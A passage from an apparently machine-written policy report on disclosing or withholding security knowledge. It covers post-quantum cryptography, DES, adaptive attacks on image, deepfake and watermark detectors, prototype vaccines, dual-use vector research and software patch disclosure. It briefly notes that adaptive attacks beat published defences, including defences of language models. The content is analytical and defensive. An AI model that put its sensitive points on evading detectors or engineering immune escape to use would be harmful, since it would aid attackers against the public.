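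NIST (2026) responded that it remained confident in its standards. But the review group expects the attack to improve, and News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using hybrids of different mathematical types, and standardising more varied designs even if they are less efficient. It also wants AI companies to report which systems resisted attacks by their models and how extensive those attacks were. Defenders need that information because a scheme may be unbroken only because nobody has attacked it.

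### DES and the attack its designers kept secret

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in the early 1970s, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The government published the whole algorithm, which satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, but kept the reasons for the design secret. Outsiders were most puzzled by the S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the data. They didn't know why the entries had the values they did, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness it could use.

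In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences in the results that occur more often than chance. In a weak cipher, these patterns are strong enough to reveal the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Even the best version needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, and replacing the S-boxes with random ones made DES much weaker.

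Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, explained why in 1994. The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

The secret protected that advantage for about sixteen years. It may also have protected users of weaker ciphers from other attackers. DES users lost no protection, because every copy of DES had the strengthened tables. But other designers could not learn from IBM's work. The Japanese company NTT published the cipher FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke its eight-round version with a tiny fraction of the messages needed to break DES.

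Secrecy also made it hard to tell sound criticism from unsound. The suspicion about the S-boxes was mistaken, but it persisted even after a Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Critics also complained, correctly, that the 56-bit key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. A public explanation of the S-boxes would have let everyone concentrate on the key's length.

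AI companies now face a version of IBM's choice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and the dates of discovery, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Unlike IBM, they told the public that the weaknesses exist and what to use instead. Outsiders still can't check the claim. This is a real drawback because, as Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* observes, people in the field normally expect evidence that anyone can audit. The secret is also unlikely to last sixteen years, because two companies made such discoveries within months.

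### When attackers adapt to a detector

Defences for image classifiers were the clearest early case of protection that failed once people studied it. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a bus by changing each pixel very slightly. He calculates the gradient, which measures how the classifier's answer responds to small changes in the image, and changes the pixels in the direction that causes an error. Many proposed defences blocked this calculation, for example by compressing or randomly resizing the image first.

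Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine such defences in 2018, all newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. The researchers read each design and adapted their attack to it, replacing a step that blocked the gradient calculation with a similar one that didn't, or averaging over the defence's random choices. Used on their own, four of the seven defences classified no images correctly under attack, two classified 5% and 9% correctly, and one 55%. The original evaluations had looked good because they mostly used attacks that the defences had been built to stop.

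Adversarial training, a defence that trains the classifier on attacked images, did not rely on hiding anything. The classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly when the attackers knew exactly how the defence worked, although that is poor protection.

Many later evaluations claimed to include an attacker who knew the defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-examined thirteen defences, most of which had been evaluated this way, and got past them all. The defences' designers had not tried hard enough to break their own work. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported similar results for language model defences.

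In 2020, Carlini and Hany Farid measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters against a detector of AI-generated faces. They scored the detector by the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photograph, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector normally scored 0.95. With changes too small to see, an attacker with no access to the detector could lower the score to 0.22, and one with a full copy could lower it to 0.0005. At both scores, the detector was worse than guessing because it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the photograph.

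So withholding the detector helped, but not nearly enough. Detectors also lose accuracy as forgers' tools improve, even if nobody is trying to evade a particular detector. Nuria Chandra and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on fakes that circulated in 2024 than on older test collections.

Attackers can damage the watermarks on a company's AI-generated images without its secret key, although the option of using a key seems to make watermarks a better defence. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, reported in 2025 that their attack, UnMarker, reduced the detection rate of the most robust watermarks they tested to 43% at best. It needed neither the detector nor any details of the scheme. A public contest in 2024 included one track in which attackers knew the watermarking method and another in which they didn't. The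 winning team removed about 95.7% of the marks with little visible damage, so keeping the method secret would not have protected these watermarks.

Signing genuine photographs is a better use of a key. The camera signs each picture, and a forger who knows the whole system still can't produce a valid signature without the key. He can remove a signature, but that only leaves the picture without proof of origin. The weak point is the equipment that holds the key. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one of them to sign a picture that wasn't authentic. The cryptography wasn't broken, and Nikon could withdraw the certificates without changing the published standard. Signatures don't help anyone judge the billions of pictures that nobody signed.

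### Testing what protection remains

Before publishing a defence, its makers should assume that the attacker has read the paper and has a working copy, and measure how much protection remains. People outside the team should run the test, with a budget like a real attacker's and a reward for breaking the defence. The makers can also publish a weakened version, as HAWK's designers did, so that an attack becomes known while the full version is still safe. Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two small versions of SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's code broke both in minutes.

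The test result has to include false alarms, since a detector that flags everything catches every forgery. Suppose that, at an acceptable rate of false alarms, a detector catches 95% of ordinary forgeries and 10% of those made by someone with a copy of the detector. If only 5% of forgers adapt, it catches about 91% of forgeries overall. If someone releases a free app for evading it and 80% adapt, it catches 27%. The detector's makers can measure the 10% catch rate before publication, but they can only guess how many forgers will adapt, and AI tools make adapting easier. A defence that works only if few forgers adapt therefore needs a replacement ready.

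If little protection remains, the makers can publish the design and keep some part of it private. A key is the best thing to withhold, provided the defence depends on it and the owner can change it. A threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alarm, is much easier to discover. An attacker who can adjust a forgery gradually and see whether it passes can halve the range of possible thresholds with each try, so ten tries locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original range. As with Swire's covered pit, secrecy helps little unless each try carries some penalty for the attacker.

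Google faced this choice with SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated images. When it described the system in October 2025, only trusted testers could use the image checker. A month later it let anyone check an image through its Gemini app. Ordinary people need a way to check pictures, but an attacker can use the same service to find out whether he has removed the mark. Google can limit how often each person uses the service, which it could not do if it had released the detector itself.

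Test sets are worth keeping private because a detector whose developers can train on the examples may do well on them and badly on everything else, and nobody will notice until it fails in use. But if the maker runs the private test, outsiders have to take its word for the result. An independent laboratory can instead hold the examples, run every new version of the detector on them, and publish the scores along with how much the attackers knew and what they spent.

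## Preparing for an unknown disease: prototype vaccines and platforms

Vaccine researchers prepare for an unknown virus by studying its likely relatives. They have no description of the threat to work from, whereas cryptographers designing post-quantum ciphers had Shor's description of the attack. The viruses that infect people belong to about 25 families. Members of a family tend to enter cells in similar ways, so researchers can use a vaccine that works against one as a starting point for the others.

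The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) calls the well-studied member a prototype pathogen. According to *Trimming tiers*, a paper on how to rank dangerous microbes, NIAID chose one or more prototypes for each family that it thought could cause a pandemic, and identified what researchers still needed to learn about each family. The method also uses a vaccine platform, a reusable way of making vaccines in which only the disease-specific part changes.

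### Finding the protein and holding its shape

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version or piece of a virus. The most useful piece is usually the surface protein that the virus uses to enter cells, because antibodies that bind to it can block infection. In many virus families, this protein has one shape before the virus enters a cell and shifts to another as the virus fuses with the cell. The best antibodies bind to the first shape, but the protein often shifts to the second when manufacturers make it on its own. Researchers therefore replace a few of its amino acids to lock it in the first shape.

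Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe lung infection in infants, shows how much this matters. In the 1960s researchers tried a vaccine made from killed virus, and some infants who received it became sicker than usual when they later caught RSV. In 2013 another group worked out the protein's first shape and locked the protein in it. Regulators approved the first RSV vaccines ten years later.

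Nipah, a bat virus that kills many of the people it infects, is a prototype for its virus family. *Structure-Based Design of Nipah Virus Vaccines* reports that mice given the Nipah protein locked in its first shape made antibodies that neutralised the virus, while mice given the protein in its second shape did not. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* argues that such work could carry over to related viruses, so drug companies' interest in it should not depend only on whether a Nipah vaccine would sell.

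Once researchers know which protein to use, they need a way to deliver it. The University of Oxford's ChAdOx1 platform uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry the protein's gene into cells, which then make the protein for a short time. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions for making the protein inside tiny particles of fat. For a new disease, makers replace the gene or mRNA and keep the factory, the quality tests and much of what they know about doses and side effects. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) argued that a platform would save useful time even if regulators allowed no shortcuts, because it speeds up the work before human trials.

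### What made the COVID-19 vaccines fast

COVID-19 was the first large test of this method. The virus that causes it belongs to the same family as the MERS coronavirus, which doctors first identified in 2012. Researchers had already learned how to lock the shape of the MERS spike, the protein that the MERS virus uses to enter cells.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Jesper Pallesen, Nianshuang Wang and colleagues publish the locked MERS spike |
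| January 2020 | Chinese scientists release the genome of the new coronavirus |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's mRNA vaccine |
| 27 July 2020 | Large efficacy trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines begin |
| November 2020 | Both trials report that the vaccines work |
| December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, and the United States authorises both |

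Delfino, Borgo and colleagues (2026) count 64 days from the publication of the genome to the first volunteer's dose in *From Global Insights to Local Action*. That speed was mostly due to earlier research. NIAID and Moderna chose their vaccine's sequence within days of seeing the genome because the two changes that had locked the MERS spike also worked in the new virus's spike. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* calls the locked spike instrumental in producing a strong immune response.

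Still, a vaccine could work without the lock. Oxford's used an unlocked spike and prevented about 70% of illness in its first trials, compared with about 95% for the mRNA vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech. The German company CureVac used the locked spike in an mRNA vaccine that lacked the chemical modification in those two, and reported 48% efficacy in 2021. Newer variants were circulating during CureVac's trial, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that decades of research on the platforms mattered at least as much as the 2017 discovery.

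Money mainly let companies do several steps at once. A company normally waits to see whether a vaccine works before it pays for the next trial or builds a production line. In 2020 governments took on the financial risk of not waiting. The United States committed up to $955 million to developing Moderna's vaccine and agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, both before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, found more than $6.7 billion in public and charitable grants for coronavirus vaccines between 2020 and 2025, about half of it in grants that began in 2020. Their count excludes companies' own spending.

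The efficacy trials were also quick because so many people were catching the disease. Such a trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. In Moderna's trial, each group had about 15,000 people, and 11 fell ill in the vaccine group compared with 185 in the placebo group, so efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94.1%. Suppose a trial of that size needs 150 cases, and the vaccine works so well that nearly all of them occur in the placebo group. The trial would take one month if 1% of the placebo group fell ill each month, but ten months if only 0.1% did.

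In another pandemic, only the time saved before the first dose could be relied on again. Governments could spend as freely, but they might choose not to. Nobody should want infections to be as common again, but trials take longer when infections are rarer, so a deadly disease that spread slowly might kill many people before a trial reached a result.

### Viruses that resist the method

Researchers have failed for forty years to make an HIV vaccine that works, even though they have had a locked version of the virus's surface protein for about a decade. A coat of sugars hides much of the protein from antibodies, and the virus mutates so fast that one patient can carry many versions. It also inserts its genes into the patient's cells early in an infection, so a vaccine has very little time to work. In January 2023 Johnson & Johnson stopped a large trial of its HIV vaccine because the vaccine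 did not prevent infection. The vaccine used the same platform as the company's Ebola and COVID-19 vaccines, which did work.

Michigan State University's *New NIH grant supports work toward universal flu, HIV vaccines* (2026) describes a project that is still investigating a basic mechanism the two viruses share. Flu changes so much that manufacturers have to update its vaccines regularly. Most manufacturers grow the virus in chickens' eggs, and Delfino and colleagues put production time at about six months, during which a different strain can take over.

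Preparedness therefore varies by pathogen family. If a vaccine already works against a family's prototype, researchers can reasonably hope to protect people against a new pathogen in that family. A fast platform speeds up vaccine development but doesn't make the vaccine effective, so it won't help where thirty years of work on the prototype have failed.

### The 100-day goal and the Bundibugyo outbreak

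The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants a vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of the world recognising a pandemic threat. Its plan includes a library of prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families, so that developers can start from a vaccine that already works against a related virus.

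A 2026 outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested these ideas. Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, which scientists first identified in Uganda in 2007. The licensed vaccine Ervebo targets a close relative, the virus that caused the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, so researchers in effect had a prototype. But when the outbreak began, they had no vaccine designed for Bundibugyo and did not know whether Ervebo would protect against it.

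Oxford adapted ChAdOx1 to Bundibugyo ebolavirus. The new vaccine carries instructions for a Bundibugyo protein, whereas Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine carries instructions for the coronavirus spike protein, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*. The Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses before the first trial in people had produced results. The vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Moderna's mRNA candidate was due to follow soon.

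| Stage | Moderna, COVID-19 | Oxford, Bundibugyo |
|---|---|---|
| To the first volunteer | 64 days from the genome | 80 days from the first reported case |
| First volunteer to efficacy trial | 133 days | about 130 days |
| Efficacy trial to authorisation | 144 days | under way |

The middle stage took almost the same time in both cases, although the teams used different platforms in very different emergencies. In that stage, researchers check that the vaccine is safe and produces an immune response, then prepare the larger trial. Better vaccine design does not shorten this stage. Even with doses ready on the day the genome appeared, Moderna's vaccine would still have needed 277 days. CEPI can reach 100 days only if developers complete the early human trials before an outbreak and regulators agree to a first authorisation before the efficacy trial has finished.

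Researchers could have run early trials of a Bundibugyo vaccine years earlier, as Oxford's first trial needed only 50 healthy adults. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *Congo-Kinshasa*, blame a lack of investment, since scientists had both the virus and the technology. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so researchers concentrated on the related virus that had caused most of the others. That was a sensible way to choose one vaccine, but it left Bundibugyo without one, and a vaccine library that covers only one virus per family will repeat the mistake.

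The outbreak grew during the delay. The Congo had confirmed more than 7,200 cases by 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and more than 12,100 by 30 November, with nearly 6,000 deaths. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports that Ervebo, which needed no new design, entered the efficacy trial only on 26 October. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026), Lurie and Kelland write for CEPI that the response was far quicker than in West Africa, where 138 days passed between the first reports and the declaration of an international emergency, compared with 12 this time.

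Those counts start when somebody reports a case, so they omit the time the virus spread unnoticed. A vaccine platform can't be used against a new disease until somebody notices that it is new. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, argues that gaps in testing delayed recognition of the outbreak even though tests for Bundibugyo existed. She recommends tests that cover whole virus families, along with regional laboratories that can sequence whatever they find.

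Like other preparations, factories decay without use. Delfino and colleagues describe a World Health Organization programme that helped manufacturers in 14 countries to make flu vaccine between 2006 and 2016. Nine won licences, and the programme added capacity for about 900 million pandemic doses a year. Several manufacturers later cut back or closed their plants because too few people bought seasonal flu vaccine. An mRNA factory has better prospects because it can make other products between emergencies, if there are customers for them.

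### American funding in 2025 and 2026

The United States has funded much of this research, but since 2025 it has withdrawn a good deal of that support. In March 2025 the government cancelled dozens of studies of vaccines and treatments for COVID-19 and other possible pandemic diseases, saying the COVID-19 pandemic was over, according to West Hawaii Today's *HHS scraps studies of vaccines and treatments for future pandemics* (2025). In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent body, closed a network of ten research centres on emerging diseases. STAT's *NIH cuts weakened network primed to respond to outbreaks like Ebola* reports that the centres were unable to help when Ebola and hantavirus broke out in 2026.

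In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against upper respiratory infections and that mutations could make them ineffective. He preferred broader vaccines, and his department had already announced a large programme using whole killed viruses.

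Kennedy was partly right, because the Omicron variant escaped many of the antibodies that the first COVID-19 vaccines produced, as Fleming and colleagues note. But those vaccines continued to prevent severe disease, and mRNA vaccines are among the easiest to update. The government also did little to find the broader vaccines he wanted. Fleming and colleagues counted about $36 million in new American grants for broadly protective coronavirus vaccines in 2024 and none in 2025. New American grants for coronavirus vaccines of every kind fell from nearly $2.5 billion over 2020–2023 to about $6 million in 2025.

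NIAID changed direction in early 2026. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reports that staff were told to delete that phrase and "biodefense" from the institute's web pages. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget then paid for work on emerging diseases and biodefence. Its leaders argued that this work had not prevented the COVID-19 pandemic or the high American death toll, and that the institute should concentrate on illnesses Americans already have. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs a centre for emerging diseases at Boston University, replied that earlier NIAID research had helped make the fast COVID-19 vaccines possible. Both claims can be true, since a vaccine that arrives after eleven months is too late to prevent a pandemic but still prevents many deaths.

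Other reports seem to contradict this retreat. NIAID's main prototype programme, ReVAMPP, is a network of centres that develop vaccines and antibodies for prototype viruses so that researchers can adapt these to closely related viruses. NIH launched the network in September 2024 and expected to spend about $100 million a year on it, "pending the availability of funds", according to the announcement carried by Publicnow (2024). In March 2026, Klein (2026) wrote in *NIAID Commits $100 Million Per Year to Pandemic Preparedness Network* as though the funding were continuing.

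Klein's article appeared on the blog of a company that sells a grant-finding service. It gives the same sum as the 2024 announcement and names no new award, so it is poor evidence of what the centres received in 2026. The centres may still have kept their grants while new funding collapsed. Fleming and colleagues count only coronavirus vaccines and assign the whole of a grant to the year it began, so a five-year award from 2024 adds nothing to their figure for 2025. Klein also writes that NIAID will review each centre near the end of its third year before funding the last two years. For awards made in 2024, that review falls in 2027, and its outcome will be much better evidence of NIAID's intentions than the programme's original budget.

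NIAID still funds some work on dangerous pathogens. In November 2026 Boston University (2026) announced a five-year NIAID award of $57.5 million for its high-containment laboratories. The State Department is also among the backers of CEPI's Bundibugyo programme. The United States continues to pay for laboratories and emergency response, but it has cut much of the work that must be finished before an emergency.

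### Vaccine research that could help an attacker

Publishing a prototype vaccine carries little risk from natural diseases, because a virus can't use the published information. Someone who wanted to make a weapon could, and a few areas of vaccine research might help them.

Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues (2022), in *Insidious Insights*, examine viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells in gene therapy and some vaccines. Many patients are already immune to the virus used as the vector, so their bodies destroy it before it can deliver the genes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help vectors escape the immune system. The vectors themselves are harmless, but Sandbrink and colleagues worry that a sufficiently general method of escape might also work in a virus that spreads between people, and so help someone create a pandemic.

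This is the transferability Shevlane and Dafoe considered. It is easy to miss here because the scientists involved don't work on dangerous pathogens, and existing rules often don't cover it. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that American institutions had to review only certain experiments on 15 listed agents, so work on a harmless vector fell outside the rules.

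Sandbrink and colleagues cite no case of anyone misusing vector research, and they acknowledge that existing methods of immune escape had limited effect. They note that at least one past weapons programme tried to engineer viruses that evade immunity. Their argument rests on how severe the harm could be and on the fact that nobody can withdraw a published method.

Vaccine developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different platform. An mRNA vaccine contains no virus, so its makers have no reason to study how a virus might escape immunity. Musunuri and colleagues recommend investing in mRNA first because it is fast and low in risk. Developers who need a viral vector can use an animal virus that few people have been exposed to, as Oxford did with its chimpanzee virus. This reduces the need to engineer the virus to escape immunity. Some research has no such substitute, including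 proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals. These especially worry Musunuri and colleagues, because developing them would require work on making a virus spread.

The choice of platform therefore affects security as well as speed, which makes the American cancellations look worse. A developer who loses support for mRNA may turn to a viral vector. The government's preferred whole-virus vaccines avoid the problem of vector engineering, but manufacturers must grow large amounts of the virus before killing it.

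Publishing the details of a vaccine is generally safer than publishing ways to evade it. A locked protein, a dose and the results of a trial help other vaccine makers a great deal and attackers very little. A general method for escaping immunity, or a list of the changes that would let a virus defeat a vaccine, helps attackers much more, though vaccine makers sometimes need that information to stay ahead of natural variants. The best time to weigh these risks is before the research starts. Musunuri and colleagues observe that many biologists now post papers online before a journal has seen them, so an editor's objection may come too late.

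### Whether preparedness deters attackers

Some advocates think that visible preparation would discourage biological attacks as well as limit their damage. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that threats of retaliation work poorly because a government may not be able to tell who released a disease, or even whether anyone did. If attackers expect the country to detect an outbreak early, contain it and recover quickly, they have less to gain. Among many other measures, the report recommends prototype vaccines and adaptable platforms for the virus families that pose the greatest risk.

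On this view, publicity is part of the defence, because a secret vaccine can't deter anybody. This is plausible for a state that wants a military advantage and calculates its chances, but less so for a group that would count a few hundred deaths and a national panic as success. The argument is also unproven, since Sherwood-Randall and colleagues do not identify an attack that preparedness prevented, and attackers who give up seldom announce it.

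Deterrence also depends on what attackers see happen in real outbreaks. In 2026, anyone following the news could see that a virus known for nearly two decades had spread for months before a vaccine designed for it reached an efficacy trial. An adversary would probably learn more from that delay than from a published strategy.

The main objection is that a visible defence may steer attackers towards whatever it leaves out. If governments publish vaccines for ten virus families, anyone can see which fifteen remain uncovered. Shapiro and Siegel raised the same concern about terrorism, where protecting one site may send attackers to another.

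Steering an attacker toward a different virus can reduce a vaccine's benefit. Suppose an attacker could cause 100 units of harm with a virus from one family and 30 with a virus from another. A vaccine reduces the first figure to 20, so he switches to the second virus and causes 30. The vaccine has prevented 70 units of harm instead of the 80 it would have prevented if he hadn't switched. As long as the attacker already knew all his options and was choosing the most harmful, making that option less harmful can't leave the defenders as a whole worse off.

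But it can leave some of them worse off, because an attacker might switch to a country that can't afford the vaccine, or to crops and livestock. The example also fails if the announcement tells him about an option he had never considered, as al-Zawahiri said the West's warnings had done. Defenders can reduce that danger by publicising what they have built without ranking the gaps that remain. They should also start with the families most likely to cause a natural pandemic, because that protection keeps its full value however attackers respond.

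### When the pathogen comes from a computer

All of this preparation assumes that the next virus will resemble one researchers have already studied. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, warn that AI models trained on proteins might design dangerous proteins unlike any on a screening list, much as Microsoft's rewritten toxins passed the DNA companies' filters. They want the United States to be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks.

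Feldman and Feldman acknowledge that an attacker with a design would still need DNA, a laboratory and a way to spread the result. The public evidence also suggests that AI models build on what already exists in nature. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first working viruses with whole genomes written by an AI model. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the team used a well-known natural virus as a template. Most of the designs the team tested did not work.

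If an attacker modified a member of a known virus family, much of the preparation would still be useful. The altered surface protein would still have to get the virus into human cells, so it would probably keep much of its structure, and researchers could put its sequence into a platform as soon as they had read the genome. Existing vaccines might fail, as they might against a natural variant. An attacker who could produce several versions would be more dangerous, because new versions could make vaccines obsolete faster than natural evolution would.

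A virus from no known family would make the prototypes useless. The platforms would still work, but researchers would have to discover which protein to target and how to stabilize its shape, which took many years for RSV. AI can also help with this work. One ReVAMPP centre, at the University of Washington, uses machine learning to design vaccines for prototype viruses, according to NIH.

Feldman and Feldman argue that attackers have the easier design problem, because a treatment has to bind to its target, be safe for patients and be practical to manufacture, and few candidates meet all three requirements. This argument is more convincing for drugs than for vaccines, because a vaccine designer only has to show the immune system the right piece of the virus, and the body then makes antibodies that bind to it.

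For vaccines, the steps after design are the bigger obstacle. Moderna's team chose a sequence in days and took most of a year to test it, so even an AI system that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have brought authorisation forward by less than a week. Feldman and Feldman also call for standby factories, faster emergency approval and regular full-scale exercises, which would save far more time. Those measures work against a virus from any family. So do some of the other measures that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend, such as protective equipment and waste-water sequencing, which can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. The less the next pathogen resembles a known one, the longer people will have to rely on such measures while they wait for a vaccine.

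## Releasing a fix that reveals the flaw

A software patch protects a computer as soon as its owner installs it. But attackers can study the patch and use what they learn to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Security specialists call a flaw an N-day when it is publicly known or fixed but still open on some systems. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed.

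### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure begins when the finder privately reports a flaw to the software's maker, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it. If nobody replies, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in. The maker confirms the flaw, identifies which versions contain it, and writes and tests a fix. It then releases the fix with an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions and rates the danger but usually doesn't explain how an attack would work. Users install the fix over the following days or months. Finally, the finder publishes the full details, often with a proof of concept.

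Fixes for many products need an extra step because one company's software contains another's. A phone maker has to take a fix from the developer of the operating system or chip software, add it to its own version and test it again. Tim Willis, who heads Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, calls the resulting delay the "upstream patch gap", according to CyberScoop's *Project Zero disclosure policy change puts vendors on early notice*. During this gap, a fix exists and may even be public, but the phone's owner can't install it yet.

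CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix is ready. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. The policy is meant to balance the public's need to know against makers' need for time to fix the flaw.

Project Zero has allowed makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had let makers choose the date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the fix, so if a maker released a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the release. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets only seven days to fix it.

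By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in Project Zero's records before it published them. In February 2015, the team began granting makers who had nearly finished a fix up to 14 days beyond its 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the extra 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 unfixed. Makers fixed four-fifths of the flaws that missed the 90-day deadline within the next two weeks, which suggests that many makers were working towards that deadline.

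The record doesn't show how quickly makers would have acted without a deadline. It also covers a famous team whose reports are hard to ignore. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers dealt with its reports before those that had no deadline. If so, part of the improvement came from moving programmers off other people's reports, some of which may have been more urgent.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within a week of filing it. The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies downstream learn that a fix is coming, and the public can measure how long the fix takes to reach devices. Willis called the policy "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Project Zero reasoned that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that somebody has found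 one. A year later, Madhavapeddy's AI agents found the OCaml flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. A product's name is a much vaguer hint than that, but it is now harder to be sure that a hint is harmless.

### Studies of disclosure and attacks before AI

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested the argument that publication puts pressure on makers, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. Disclosure made a maker 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers repaired severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private.

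However, finders decide which flaws to publish at once, and they may keep a very dangerous one quiet. Statistical methods can adjust for a flaw's severity but not for everything the finder knew about it. The data also come from the early 2000s, when many makers had no regular process for security updates and so had more room to improve.

Publishing a flaw to get it patched faster is worthwhile only if publication doesn't cause more attacks than the faster patch prevents. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on flaws that were secret, published without a patch, and patched. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a patch was the first public notice of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers who learn from patches would produce this pattern, but a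 patch and its advisory usually appear together, so the study can't show which of them attackers used.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. Their attack data were intrusion-detection alerts from one security company's clients in 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper for a university course. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the clients, but the total number of attacks did not change.

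The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, when fewer systems have been patched. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, a 2020 study by Kenna Security, a company that helped businesses decide which flaws to fix first, found that organisations had repaired half of their affected systems about a month after a patch and 80% after about five months. At those rates, an attacker who picks an affected system at random is two and a half times as likely to find it unpatched after one month (50%) as after five (20%).

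Mitra and Ransbotham's alerts record attempted attacks, many of which may have failed. The clients were also paying for protection, so they may not represent firms in general. Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders. This result is more worrying in 2026 than when it was published, because more than 100,000 flaws have already been disclosed this year, leaving defenders constantly overstretched.

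In Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports, the research firm Cyentia Institute analyzed what happened when somebody published exploit code, including proofs of concept, before a patch existed. Volume 6 studied 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers later exploited. Exploitation came 47 days earlier on average when the code preceded the patch. A year later, Volume 7 gave the figure as 98 days.

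The two figures measure the same difference over different periods. Volume 6 followed its flaws for about 15 months. Volume 7 used flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and followed exploitation for up to two years after the patch. The gap between the two groups of flaws is fairly small for the first attacks and grows for later ones, so a longer study produces a larger average. Kenna warned readers not to get "overly caught up" in the numbers. Anyone planning a disclosure can conclude that early exploit code brought attacks forward by weeks or months, but shouldn't treat either number as fixed in a calculation.

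Volume 7 also tested whether early exploit code frightened organisations into patching sooner or helped security companies write detection rules sooner. Both happened later when the code came out before the patch. Organisations took 63 days on average to patch, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with published exploit code accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

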